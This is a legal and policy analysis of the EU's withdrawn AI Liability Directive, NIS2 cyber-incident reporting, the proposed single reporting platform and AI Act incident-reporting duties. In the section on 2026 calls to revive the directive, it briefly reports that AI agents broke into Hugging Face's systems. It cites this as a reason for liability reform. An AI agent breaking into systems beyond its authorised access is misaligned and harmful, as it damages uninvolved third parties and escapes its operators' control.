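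In her claim against the developer, the records would help her prove that the training data fell short of the required quality. It is reasonably likely that this lowered her score, so the court would presume that it did. The developer could rebut the presumption by rerunning her application with a model trained on balanced data, and she would lose if she still came 600th out of 1,400.

If she won, national law would decide her compensation, which might be small because there was only one job and even a fair system would have shortlisted 39 other people. A French judge could compensate her for the lost chance of getting the job. German equality law caps an applicant's compensation from the employer for non-material harm at three months' salary if she would not have got the job even in a fair selection. The presumption of a causal link would not help her where national law gives her no claim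 against a developer for such a loss.

The result would also change if a recruiter had glanced at the ranking and clicked "reject". The employer and the developer would then have cited recital 15 and said that a human had decided. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), thought that courts could have closed this loophole by following *Schufa Holding*, a 2023 ruling on credit scores, and treating a decision as the machine's if the machine's recommendation had largely shaped it. That is plausible, but a claimant would have had to argue for it in court, perhaps as far as the EU Court of Justice.

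### Too little, too much or too early

In *The European AI liability directives* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, criticised the Commission's approach as half-hearted because AI liability would rest mainly on disclosure and a set of narrow presumptions. Hacker wanted a single, fully harmonising regulation to replace the two directives on product liability and on AI.

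A regulation would have stopped member states from changing its wording in national law. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from a similar test in their drafts for the product liability directive. The Verfassungsblog article argues that vague thresholds in the AI proposal, such as "excessively difficult" and "plausibility", would undermine harmonisation. Even with a regulation, judges would have interpreted the words in the light of 27 national ideas of fault and loss, unless the regulation defined those too, and governments have never come close to agreeing on such definitions.

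Mindy Duffourc, in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, found a more basic weakness. The presumption helps only after the claimant has established fault, and with an opaque medical system it is often unclear who, if anyone, was at fault. Duffourc would let national courts adapt their own rules first and build any common approach on that experience. This would respect legal traditions at no cost to the legislature, but the first victims would have to pay lawyers and experts to find out what the law is. The Commission's experts estimated that lawyers' fees in Austria would be €6,500 to €58,000 higher in a case involving AI, a wide range that shows how uncertain the estimate was.

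Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for it for operators of high-risk AI systems. A September 2024 study by the Parliament's research service recommended a mix of fault and strict liability. According to the Parliament's timeline of the file, the study also recommended a regulation on software liability instead of a directive on AI. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, argued in a July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee that high-risk systems should be subject to strict liability, with a single responsible operator.

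The Commission considered strict liability in 2022 and put it off. Most businesses called it disproportionate, and products that might justify it, such as robots moving among the public, were not yet widely available. The Commission proposed to reconsider it five years after the directive had taken effect in national law. The argument about availability is much weaker now that many AI agents act on their own. The argument about proportionality is still a serious one, at least for the people who use AI. A small clinic that buys a system cannot inspect its design, and under strict liability it would pay for errors it could not prevent.

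Other critics thought the proposal went too far. The *position on the European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* (2023) from Eurochambres, the federation of European chambers of commerce, called some of the changes "systemically alien" to national civil procedure. Some governments shared this worry about court-ordered disclosure but still accepted disclosure in the 2024 product liability directive.

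The Parliament's Internal Market Committee concluded in May 2025 that a directive was premature and unnecessary, and asked the Legal Affairs Committee, the lead committee on the file, to propose rejection. The objection had some merit, because states had not yet transposed the new product liability directive and many duties in the AI Act did not yet apply, so nobody could tell how large a gap would remain. Czechia had made a similar point in the Council, noting that no court cases showed a need for the law.

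But the lack of cases proves very little. It could mean that existing law works well enough, that AI has done little harm, or, as the Commission argued, that victims don't sue because they cannot prove their claims. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of abandoned and settled claims, which nobody keeps.

### The withdrawal

The member states had never shown much enthusiasm. Authorities from only five of them answered the Commission's consultation, and they disagreed. The Commission then held a workshop, where most governments neither supported nor opposed the idea.

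The European Parliament and the Council set the proposed directive aside until they had agreed on the AI Act. In the summer of 2024, the European Commission sent governments a version that matched the final act. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes the main objections that governments then raised in the Council. Disclosure of evidence caused the most discussion when Hungary, which was chairing the Council's meetings, sent round a questionnaire. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania noted that they had no comparable procedure. By October, France was saying that the proposal did not seem justified and might "do more harm than good". Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations, and even governments that liked the proposal's aims, such as the Dutch and Swedish ones, found it too complex.

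France, Belgium, Czechia and Austria did not yet form a blocking minority. Together they have about 22% of the EU's population, and a group needs more than 35% to stop a law. They would have needed Germany, or Italy and perhaps a smaller state. The Council never voted, so nobody knows whether they would have won that support.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Three weeks earlier Axel Voss, the German conservative leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, had published a timetable running into 2026. According to Nannini, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was publicly defending it on the day his colleagues decided to drop it. Voss accused the Commission of choosing "a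 Wild West approach" that would benefit only big technology companies.

The Parliament and the Council had six months to object. Some members of the Parliament and some governments did, but the Commission confirmed its decision in July. The withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, a notice by the European Association of Private International Law.

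Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave another reason for the withdrawal, saying that member states would "apply the rules in different ways" under the directive (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). This is true of every directive, including the one on product liability that the Commission has since cited as part of the answer.

Some people suspected American pressure. The Commission announced the withdrawal during an AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation and met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the Parliament, asked for the Commission's documents on the decision and sued when it did not provide them. The timing is suggestive, but the objections in the Council predated the summit by several months.

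### The calls to revive it in 2026

Accidents with AI agents revived discussion of AI liability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Commission began looking into agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said that several members of the Parliament now saw gaps in the law because companies' experiments could harm uninvolved people and businesses.

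On 22 October 2026 the dispute came up in a plenary debate in Strasbourg on global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" and that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Von der Leyen has relied on the votes of all three politicians' parties.

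The Commission blamed the withdrawal on national governments. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council" and had not expected an agreement soon. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports this account, and what is known of the Council's discussions supports it. Síkela added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had disputed that argument in an interview a few days earlier, saying that fines punish a company without compensating anyone and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation.

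Benifei is right about the gap, but bringing back the 2022 text would not close it for a victim like Hugging Face. A company whose systems an agent has damaged needs a fault claim, which the 2022 proposal would have allowed. But a general-purpose agent in a test is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, so the company would have had no right to disclosure. To rely on the presumption of a causal link, it would first have had to prove that the developer had broken a duty of care, and the obvious place to look for proof would be the developer's test records. Covering this kind of accident would take a different law, probably one with wider disclosure or strict liability for some activities.

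### Instrument, subject or politics

The Commission proposed the AI liability directive and the 2024 product liability directive on the same day, under the same treaty article and to the same governments. In October 2024, while France was telling the Council that AI liability rules did not seem justified, the EU adopted the product liability directive, with court-ordered disclosure and presumptions that go further than those in the AI proposal. The AI proposal therefore cannot have failed because it was a directive. A regulation would probably have met more opposition, because governments that disliked fitting a disclosure procedure into their codes would have objected even more to a uniform one whose wording they could not change.

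The proposal's subject matter helps explain why it was withdrawn. Product liability had been EU law for almost 40 years, so every member state already had a statute to amend. Fault liability belongs to general national tort law, which the EU had barely touched, and it applies to far more defendants than just manufacturers. The proposal also offered businesses very little. The product liability directive limits how strict national rules can be, but the AI proposal would have made claims against businesses easier in every member state while leaving 27 sets of rules on fault and loss in place.

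Nannini argues that the withdrawal increased complexity and hurts small European companies most because they cannot afford lawyers in every country. That burden is real, but most of it would have remained under the directive, because a start-up selling in ten states would still have needed to know ten definitions of fault and ten lists of recoverable losses. Frattone's view that the withdrawal harms victims more than businesses fits the directive's text better.

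The proposal died when it did for political reasons. The Commission had made simplification its priority and had little reason to spend effort on a file that France opposed and few companies wanted. Under a different Commission, it might have survived another year or two in the Council's working group, where the proposal for a general directive on equal treatment had been waiting for unanimity since 2008. The liability proposal had better prospects because it needed only a qualified majority, but somebody would still have had to persuade one or two large states that the problem existed. A few judgments in which victims of AI lost only because they could not prove causation would help a new proposal more than another economic estimate.

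## Incident reporting under a directive: the record of NIS2

In December 2022, while the AI liability proposal was pending, the EU adopted a directive that requires organisations to report serious cyber incidents. Known as NIS2, it replaced a 2016 directive on network and information security. Its aim, given in the full title of *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (EUR-Lex, 2022), is "a high common level of cybersecurity across the Union". It covers organisations in 18 sectors, including hospitals, power companies, railways and public offices. It has no reporting duty specific to AI, but it is a good test of whether directives, which partly aligned product liability rules, can also align incident reporting.

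### Seven points on which reporting rules can differ

Suppose a company runs private clinics in Belgium, Germany and Italy through three subsidiaries, each with about 300 staff. At eight o'clock on a Friday evening its engineers discover that criminals have locked the patient records system that all the clinics share, and copied some of the files. National rules on reporting such an attack can differ on seven points:

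1. Who must report.
2. What kind of incident triggers the duty.
3. How soon the report is due.
4. Which authority receives it.
5. What form it takes, including the questions, the language and the website.
6. What happens to an organisation that fails to report.
7. What others may do with the report later, such as a prosecutor, a foreign authority or a patient's lawyer.

Article 23 of NIS2 requires three reports. The clinics must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, in this case by Saturday evening, and indicate whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours, by Monday evening, they must send a notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact. A final report on the cause and the remedies is due a month after that notification or, if the incident is still going on, a month after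 they have dealt with it. The authority can ask for updates in between. It should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the clinics ask for it.

Article 5 makes NIS2 a minimum harmonisation measure, so states may adopt rules that ensure a higher level of cybersecurity.

| Point | What NIS2 fixes | What it leaves to the states |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, and some small ones | Whether to add local councils, schools and others |
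| Trigger | A general definition of a significant incident | Thresholds, except for certain digital companies |
| Deadline | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Shorter deadlines |
| Recipient | The national response team or another competent authority | Which authority, and how many |
| Form | The minimum content of each report | Questionnaires, languages and websites |
| Penalty | How high the maximum fine must at least be | Actual fines, and whether public bodies pay any |
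| Later use | Sharing with affected states, and no added liability for the mere act of notifying | Use of the report in court or by the press |

### Who reports, and about what

NIS2 did most to align national rules on who must report, because its predecessor had done so badly on this. The 2016 directive let each state identify the operators that had to report. In 2019 the Commission found that one state had identified 20 operators and another 10,897. NIS2 replaced national selection with a size rule. It generally covers organisations in the listed sectors with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million, so a clinic company with 300 staff is covered in every member state.

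States still differ slightly in which organisations they cover. Italy added local public transport companies and certain cultural bodies, and France's bill includes towns with more than 30,000 inhabitants. These additions are lawful because the directive sets only a minimum. Germany, by contrast, lets a company disregard activities that are negligible within its business as a whole, so a furniture maker with solar panels on its roof does not count as an electricity producer. This exception is sensible, but the directive does not contain it and does not allow states to cover less than it requires.

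The trigger for reporting is much less uniform. An incident is significant under NIS2 if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The directive gives no figures. Everyone would report the Friday attack, but most incidents are less serious. Suppose a failed software update makes the clinics' records unavailable for 40 minutes. The German act repeats the directive's general definition, so the German clinics have to decide whether the disruption was severe. Italy's cybersecurity agency lists basic incident types, including a breach of the service levels an organisation has set for itself. The Italian clinics must therefore report the incident if their own limit for an outage was 30 minutes, but not if it was two hours.

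NIS2 required the Commission itself to define significant incidents for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and a few similar businesses. The Commission did so in an implementing regulation, which, unlike a directive, applies in the same words across the EU. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, unless the interruption was scheduled. Any of the listed businesses must report an incident that causes a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

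Lawmakers treated these companies differently because they serve the whole Union, and NIS2 places most of them under the authority of a single state, the one where they have their main establishment. If reporting thresholds differed between states, a social network's choice of headquarters would determine which failures it had to report. The same reasoning applies better to a company that sells one AI model in 27 countries than to a hospital.

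However, the thresholds depend on a national duty to report. The Commission adopted the regulation on 17 October 2024, the last day for transposition, when most states had not yet put that duty into law. A cloud provider in one of those states therefore had a precise EU definition of a significant incident but no obligation under NIS2 to report one.

### Deadlines, recipients and forms

States have mostly copied the three deadlines, and their laws differ less on this than on the other six points. Italy keeps an older regime for networks it considers vital to national security. Operators of those networks must report listed incidents within six hours and the most serious ones within one hour.

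"Higher protection" has a plain meaning in product liability but not in incident reporting, where shorter deadlines are not clearly better. An authority that hears of an attack after one hour can warn others sooner, but the engineers who understand the attack have to fill in a form during that hour, and the form will contain little information because they do not know much yet. Lower thresholds also bring in more reports, and an authority with a small staff may read them all less carefully. A clause that permits a "higher level" is therefore hard to apply to reporting rules, because people may disagree about which rules are higher.

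The directive lets each state choose who receives incident reports, and states have chosen according to how they already organise their administration. The Belgian clinics report to one national cybersecurity centre, the German ones to an office run jointly by the federal agencies for information security and civil protection, and the Italian ones to a team inside the national cybersecurity agency. A Finnish clinic reports to the authority that supervises its sector. Ireland's bill would have twelve sectoral authorities overseeing compliance, led by the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026).

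These arrangements differ, but none is stricter than another. Neither minimum nor maximum harmonisation solves this problem, because neither makes two states ask the same question on the same form. In tort law, a state's freedom to choose form and methods affects how a code expresses a right, but in reporting it determines much of what a company has to deal with during an incident.

*NIS2 Incident Reporting*, a guide from the compliance vendor Legiscope, therefore advises organisations to work out the applicable national law and the reporting channel before an incident occurs. The clinic group needs to do this three times. By Monday evening it must file three early warnings, three notifications and, because each subsidiary is responsible for its own patients' data, three data protection reports. The three final reports bring the total to twelve filings to six authorities about one attack.

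### Fines, and what happens to the report

NIS2 requires every member state to set a maximum fine for failing to report of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for "essential entities", which include large healthcare companies. For the other entities it covers, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. These figures apply to the maximum fine the law allows, not to the fines authorities impose, so a state's law can comply even if its authority never fines anyone more than €5,000.

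NIS2 lets each state decide whether to fine public bodies. Finland does not fine them, Sweden fines them up to 10 million kronor (a little under €1 million), and Italy fines essential public bodies between €25,000 and €125,000. A public hospital and a private clinic in the same city can therefore face very different penalties for hiding the same kind of attack, and the difference varies by country.

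The directive gives the least attention to how reports are used later, which may matter most for learning from incidents. If an incident concerns several states, the authority that hears of it must tell the other affected states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without undue delay. Every three months each state sends ENISA a summary with anonymised figures. These summaries give the Union statistics, but because they omit names and details, a Spanish hospital will not learn from them that its supplier's software failed in Poland last month, unless somebody has already noticed the connection.

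Under NIS2, the mere act of notifying must not increase an organisation's liability. The directive leaves it to national procedure and freedom of information laws to determine whether a patient's lawyer can obtain the report and whether the prosecutor may use what it reveals. Even the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly, left room for this kind of difference. German law forbids authorities to use a company's data breach report in proceedings to fine it unless the company agrees, and the GDPR has no such rule. A company that operates in several countries has to write each report for the least protective one, so its reports are cautiously worded and less informative.

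### Two years of transposition

Member states had to transpose NIS2 by 17 October 2024. On 28 November, the European Commission sent letters of formal notice to 23 states, all but Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania. It sent reasoned opinions to 19 states on 7 May 2025. By January 2026, about 20 of the 27 had finished transposing the directive, according to Compliance Hub (2026), a compliance website.

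On 8 July 2026 the Commission referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice for failing to notify complete transposition of NIS2. It asked the Court to impose a lump sum plus daily penalties until they do (European Commission, *July infringements package*, 2026). The four countries were more than 20 months late (The Record, *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*). The referral came 19 months after the Commission's first letter, though its target was 12. If the Court takes as long as it did in the whistleblower cases, it will rule between autumn 2027 and summer 2028. In 2021 the Court ordered Spain to pay €15 million, plus €89,000 for each further day of delay, for not transposing a directive on police use of personal data.

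The referral has not produced quick results everywhere. The French National Assembly began examining its bill only in November 2026, and Marchive (2026), in *NIS 2 est enfin arrivé à l'Assemblée*, warned that its passage might not be smooth. The Irish government published its bill in early December, more than two years after the deadline.

Ireland's delay matters to other member states because several of the largest American online platforms have their European headquarters in Dublin. Under the main establishment rule, they would probably answer to the Irish authorities for the whole Union. Until the bill becomes law, Ireland relies on the 2018 rules that transposed the old directive, and those rules do not cover social networks. An attack on one of these platforms could therefore affect a German user's account without any NIS2 law yet requiring the platform to report it.

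Late transposition is also harder to remedy in reporting than in liability, because consistent interpretation and claims against the state help only if somebody can go to court over a right and a loss. Nobody has a personal right to have a hospital report its cyberattack to an agency, and hardly anyone could prove a loss caused by its failure to report. The state also can't enforce a directive against the hospital if the state itself failed to transpose it. The remaining remedy is the Commission's infringement procedure, and ransomware attacks continue during the two years it takes.

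The dates of national laws understate the delay in incident reporting. Italy was one of the four states that met the deadline, but its decree gave organisations nine months after registration before they had to report incidents, so the duty began in January 2026. Germany's law had taken effect a month earlier, in December 2025. The Commission counts the laws that states have notified, which can be in place long before the first report arrives.

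### Four laws and their clocks

NIS2 is one of several EU laws that may require a report about the same event. Three of the others are regulations. The GDPR covers breaches of personal data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial companies, and replaces the NIS2 reporting duty for them. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, from routers to apps, and its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026.

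| Law | First report | Second report | Final report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (directive) | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the second report | National response team or competent authority |
| GDPR (regulation) | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Further details as they emerge | None required | National data protection authority |
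| DORA (regulation) | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the latest intermediate report | National financial supervisor |
| Cyber Resilience Act (regulation) | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the second report for severe incidents, 14 days after a fix exists for exploited vulnerabilities | National response team and ENISA, through one EU platform |

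The table gives little support to the idea that directives cause the confusion and regulations fix it. Three of the four laws use a 72-hour period that starts when the organisation becomes aware, while DORA's starts when the organisation has sent its first report. Each law also has its own test for what must be reported. The GDPR requires organisations to report a breach of personal data unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, while NIS2 can require a report when a service is disrupted. EU lawmakers wrote all of these rules themselves, in four separate negotiations, and did not make them match.

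Within a single law, however, regulations are clearly more uniform than directives. DORA sets common thresholds and templates, so a bank in Lisbon and one in Riga answer the same questions. It also applied on schedule, in January 2025. In July 2026, 18 months after the deadline, the European Commission sent letters to Spain, France and Latvia because they had not notified all the national measures on penalties and supervisory powers that DORA requires. Banks in those countries still had to report incidents from the start. Irish banks have the same duty, while Irish hospitals will not have to report under NIS2 until Ireland's parliament passes the law that implements it.

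### The plan for a single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single website for filing the reports that most of these duties require. The plan is part of the Digital Omnibus, a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR, NIS2 and several other digital laws. ENISA would build the site, which would pass each report to every authority entitled to it. National authorities would still follow up on the incidents.

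The Commission explained the details to governments in February 2026, in slides attached to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). ENISA would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to build the platform. It would pilot the platform for each law in turn, and the Commission would then assess whether it was reliable and confidential. If it was not, the start could be delayed to 24 months after entry into force. Organisations could fill in a report in stages, and states with their own portals could connect them to the platform.

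The Commission estimated that its plan would cost €6 million, plus €500,000 for each additional law, and need eight staff for maintenance. A national platform covering only two or three laws would cost each state between €150,000 and €1.5 million, or more for a complex one, and need two to four staff. Across 27 states, that comes to between €4 million and €40 million, and 54 to 108 staff. The comparison favours the Commission's plan, but it relies on the Commission's own figures and leaves out that some states have already paid for portals they would keep running anyway.

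The planned platform does not cover AI Act reports. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a March collection of national comments on the proposal, includes Luxembourg's list of the laws that the platform is supposed to serve: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the rules on critical infrastructure, electronic identification, electricity grids and aviation. Luxembourg's regulator, which supervises both NIS2 and AI systems, asked for the AI Act to be added. If attackers tampered with an AI system that reads the clinics' scans and a patient came to harm, the attack could be reported through the single entry point, but the AI system's provider would have to report the same event separately under the AI Act.

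### Why governments turned it down

Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands told the Council that they shared a position on the single entry point and had drafted changes together. France also pointed to a paper that these four countries supported, along with Spain and Sweden. The paper argues that reporting rules differ in substance and that a common website does not change this. They proposed harmonising the notification rules themselves and adding an EU information point for organisations that don't know where to report.

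The paper's diagnosis is right. A single entry point would change who receives reports, or at least where they are sent, and perhaps their form, but not the thresholds, the fines or the later use of reports. The Commission partly conceded this when it concluded from its technical workshops that NIS2 needs common templates. But the diagnosis is an odd reason to reject the website, because the Union could have both the website and common rules. The argument also comes from governments with a mixed record of harmonising these rules. Three of the paper's six backers, France, Spain and the Netherlands, are the ones the Commission has since taken to Court for not transposing NIS2.

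Their other worries are more serious. Reports describe weaknesses that an organisation may not have fixed yet, so a platform that collected them from 27 countries would be an attractive target for attackers. ENISA answered that the system could work without storing reports centrally. Authorities also fear losing the direct contact with companies that they depend on in a crisis. A hospital manager who knows the people at the national centre will call sooner and say more than one who has to fill in a web form in another country. The Commission replied that direct channels would stay open.

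Luxembourg welcomed the plan, provided that ENISA's platform could connect to the country's existing tools and that the way authorities handle reports did not change. It also asked what happens when a company notifies the wrong authority, and how other countries will see reports about cross-border incidents if those reports stay on a server in Luxembourg. Keeping reports on national servers makes them safer from theft, but it makes it harder to notice when the same failure has occurred in several countries.

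Companies wanted the website. BSA, a software industry group, complained that the Council's drafts would bring back "fragmented and overlapping national reporting channels". FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an appeal from the data and marketing industry, asked for one mechanism aligned with NIS2 in place of 27 contact points. Industry groups usually ask for lighter duties, but on this point the public's interest is not obviously different from theirs, because an engineer copying the same facts into a third form has less time to restore patient records.

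A competing paper in the Council of the EU reduced ENISA's role to a public website that would tell organisations when, where and how to report and direct them to national portals. States would remain the only direct recipients of reports. By June 2026 the Council's presidency was discussing a new Article 23b on national entry points. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that agreement on the whole package was delayed that month, when Germany and seven other states asked for more time.

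The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 under the presidency of Ireland, itself a defendant in a case over NIS2. Each state would have a national entry point and the EU would have an information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The mandate also contains provisions "towards a harmonised framework for incident notification", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but this wording leaves open how far notification would be harmonised.

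The European Parliament had no position when the Council agreed its own, and negotiations between them cannot start without one. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. They disagree mostly about privacy. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2026), analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online tracking alone. Incident reporting is a minor part of the package. Even if Parliament accepted the Commission's version and the law entered into force in spring 2027, the platform would be unlikely to open before autumn 2028.

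Under the Council's version, the clinic group would report to three addresses instead of six, assuming that each national entry point takes both cyber and data protection reports. Under the Commission's version, it would report to one. Either way, the group would still have to work out what triggers a report in each of the three countries and, unless there is a common form, answer three sets of questions.

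The Commission could introduce a common form without waiting for the Omnibus. Article 23 of NIS2 already lets it prescribe the information, format and procedure of notifications by implementing act, with a committee of member states voting on the draft. It set thresholds for cloud companies this way in 2024 and could extend them to other sectors. Governments that say they want harmonised rules more than a shared website could ask for these measures now, and their committee votes would show whether they support harmonisation in practice.

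## Incident reporting under a regulation, and where the analogy fails

Because the AI Act is a regulation, its reporting duties bind companies in the same words in every member state. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, to report such incidents to the AI Office, a department of the Commission.

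### Two duties and their deadlines

The Act defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

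The regulation does not require anyone to report a near miss, such as when a dispatcher notices in time that a program has ranked an emergency call wrongly.

Article 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

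Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model is presumed to be one if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists them.

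| | High-risk AI systems | Most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Authority of the state where the incident happened | AI Office |
| Disrupted critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | A complete report, with no fixed date | Every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
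| Source of the deadlines | The Act | A voluntary code |

Companies sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A provider that hasn't signed still has to report incidents without undue delay, but the AI Office would have to argue what counts as undue delay in each case.

### The Commission's draft guidance

The Commission had to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It produced a draft that September, and Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which already gives the new dates for the high-risk rules.

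The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even when a human decision came in between. One of its examples is a doctor who relies on a wrong analysis of a scan and chooses the wrong treatment. The withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would not have covered such cases, so a provider may have to report an accident for which the proposal would have given the patient no help.

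The draft is narrower than the Act on fundamental rights. The Act covers any infringement of the relevant duties, whereas the Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. A recruitment system that excludes women would qualify, but one rejected engineer's suspicion that it had excluded her probably would not. The Commission sensibly wants to keep authorities from being overwhelmed by reports that need no action, but a court may not accept a threshold that is not in the Act.

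The weakest part is the treatment of overlapping duties. Under Article 73(9), providers of certain high-risk systems need to report only breaches of fundamental rights if they are already subject to an equivalent EU reporting duty. The Commission applies this exception to all AI systems used in running electricity, water, gas and traffic, because NIS2 and the directive on critical entities already cover those sectors. But the exception depends on the provider's own duties, and a software company that sells a load-balancing program to a grid operator may have no duty under either directive. On the Commission's reading, the company would not have to report a blackout that its program caused, and the two-day reporting limit for critical infrastructure would rarely apply.

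Elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission says that an irreversible disruption an operator has reported under NIS2 also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. The two passages are hard to reconcile. Under both, the regulation's reach also depends on directives that some states transposed years late. The Commission promised to explain the overlaps later.

### When Article 73 starts to apply

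Commentators disagree about whether the reporting duty is already in force. Most high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

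Latvijas Banka gives the same two dates for incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital laws, lists Article 73 as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

The wording supports the database. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The law firm White & Case also reads the delay as limited to Chapter III in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products, the new wording brings reporting forward by a year, because the old Article 113 had set August 2027 for those systems and all the related duties.

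But Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk. Article 111(2) supports this reading, because it applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 73 therefore formally applies but covers no systems before December 2027, so Latvijas Banka's dates are right in practice.

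Other parts of the amending regulation fit this reading. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that providers are supposed to use to notice incidents. It must also write rules for machinery that reflect Article 73 and apply by August 2028. No court has ruled on the question.

Article 111(2) has a larger effect than a 16-month delay. A private employer's recruitment system that goes on sale in November 2027 comes under the reporting duty only if its provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Most AI products change often, so few will stay exempt forever, but providers have a reason to describe every change as minor.

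### A death in Porto

Suppose a Danish company launches a program in January 2028 that ranks emergency calls, and the ambulance service in Porto buys it. On Sunday 5 March a woman rings because she is short of breath. The program gives her a low priority, the ambulance takes 50 minutes, and she dies.

| Date in March 2028 | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | A supervisor in Porto listens to the call and suspects the program | The service must tell the company and the authority immediately, which the draft guidance takes to mean within 24 hours |
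| Tuesday 7 | The company learns of the death | The 10-day limit starts |
| Thursday 9 | The company's logs suggest that the program misjudged the call | The company must now report immediately, though the report may be incomplete |
| Thursday 16 | | Last day for the Portuguese authority to take appropriate measures, if the report arrived on the 9th |
| Friday 17 | | Last day to report, if the company has found no likely link earlier |

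The deadline might fall a day sooner, because Article 73 counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident, and the service in Porto learned of it on Monday. More likely, the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place because the provider cannot be reached. The draft treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

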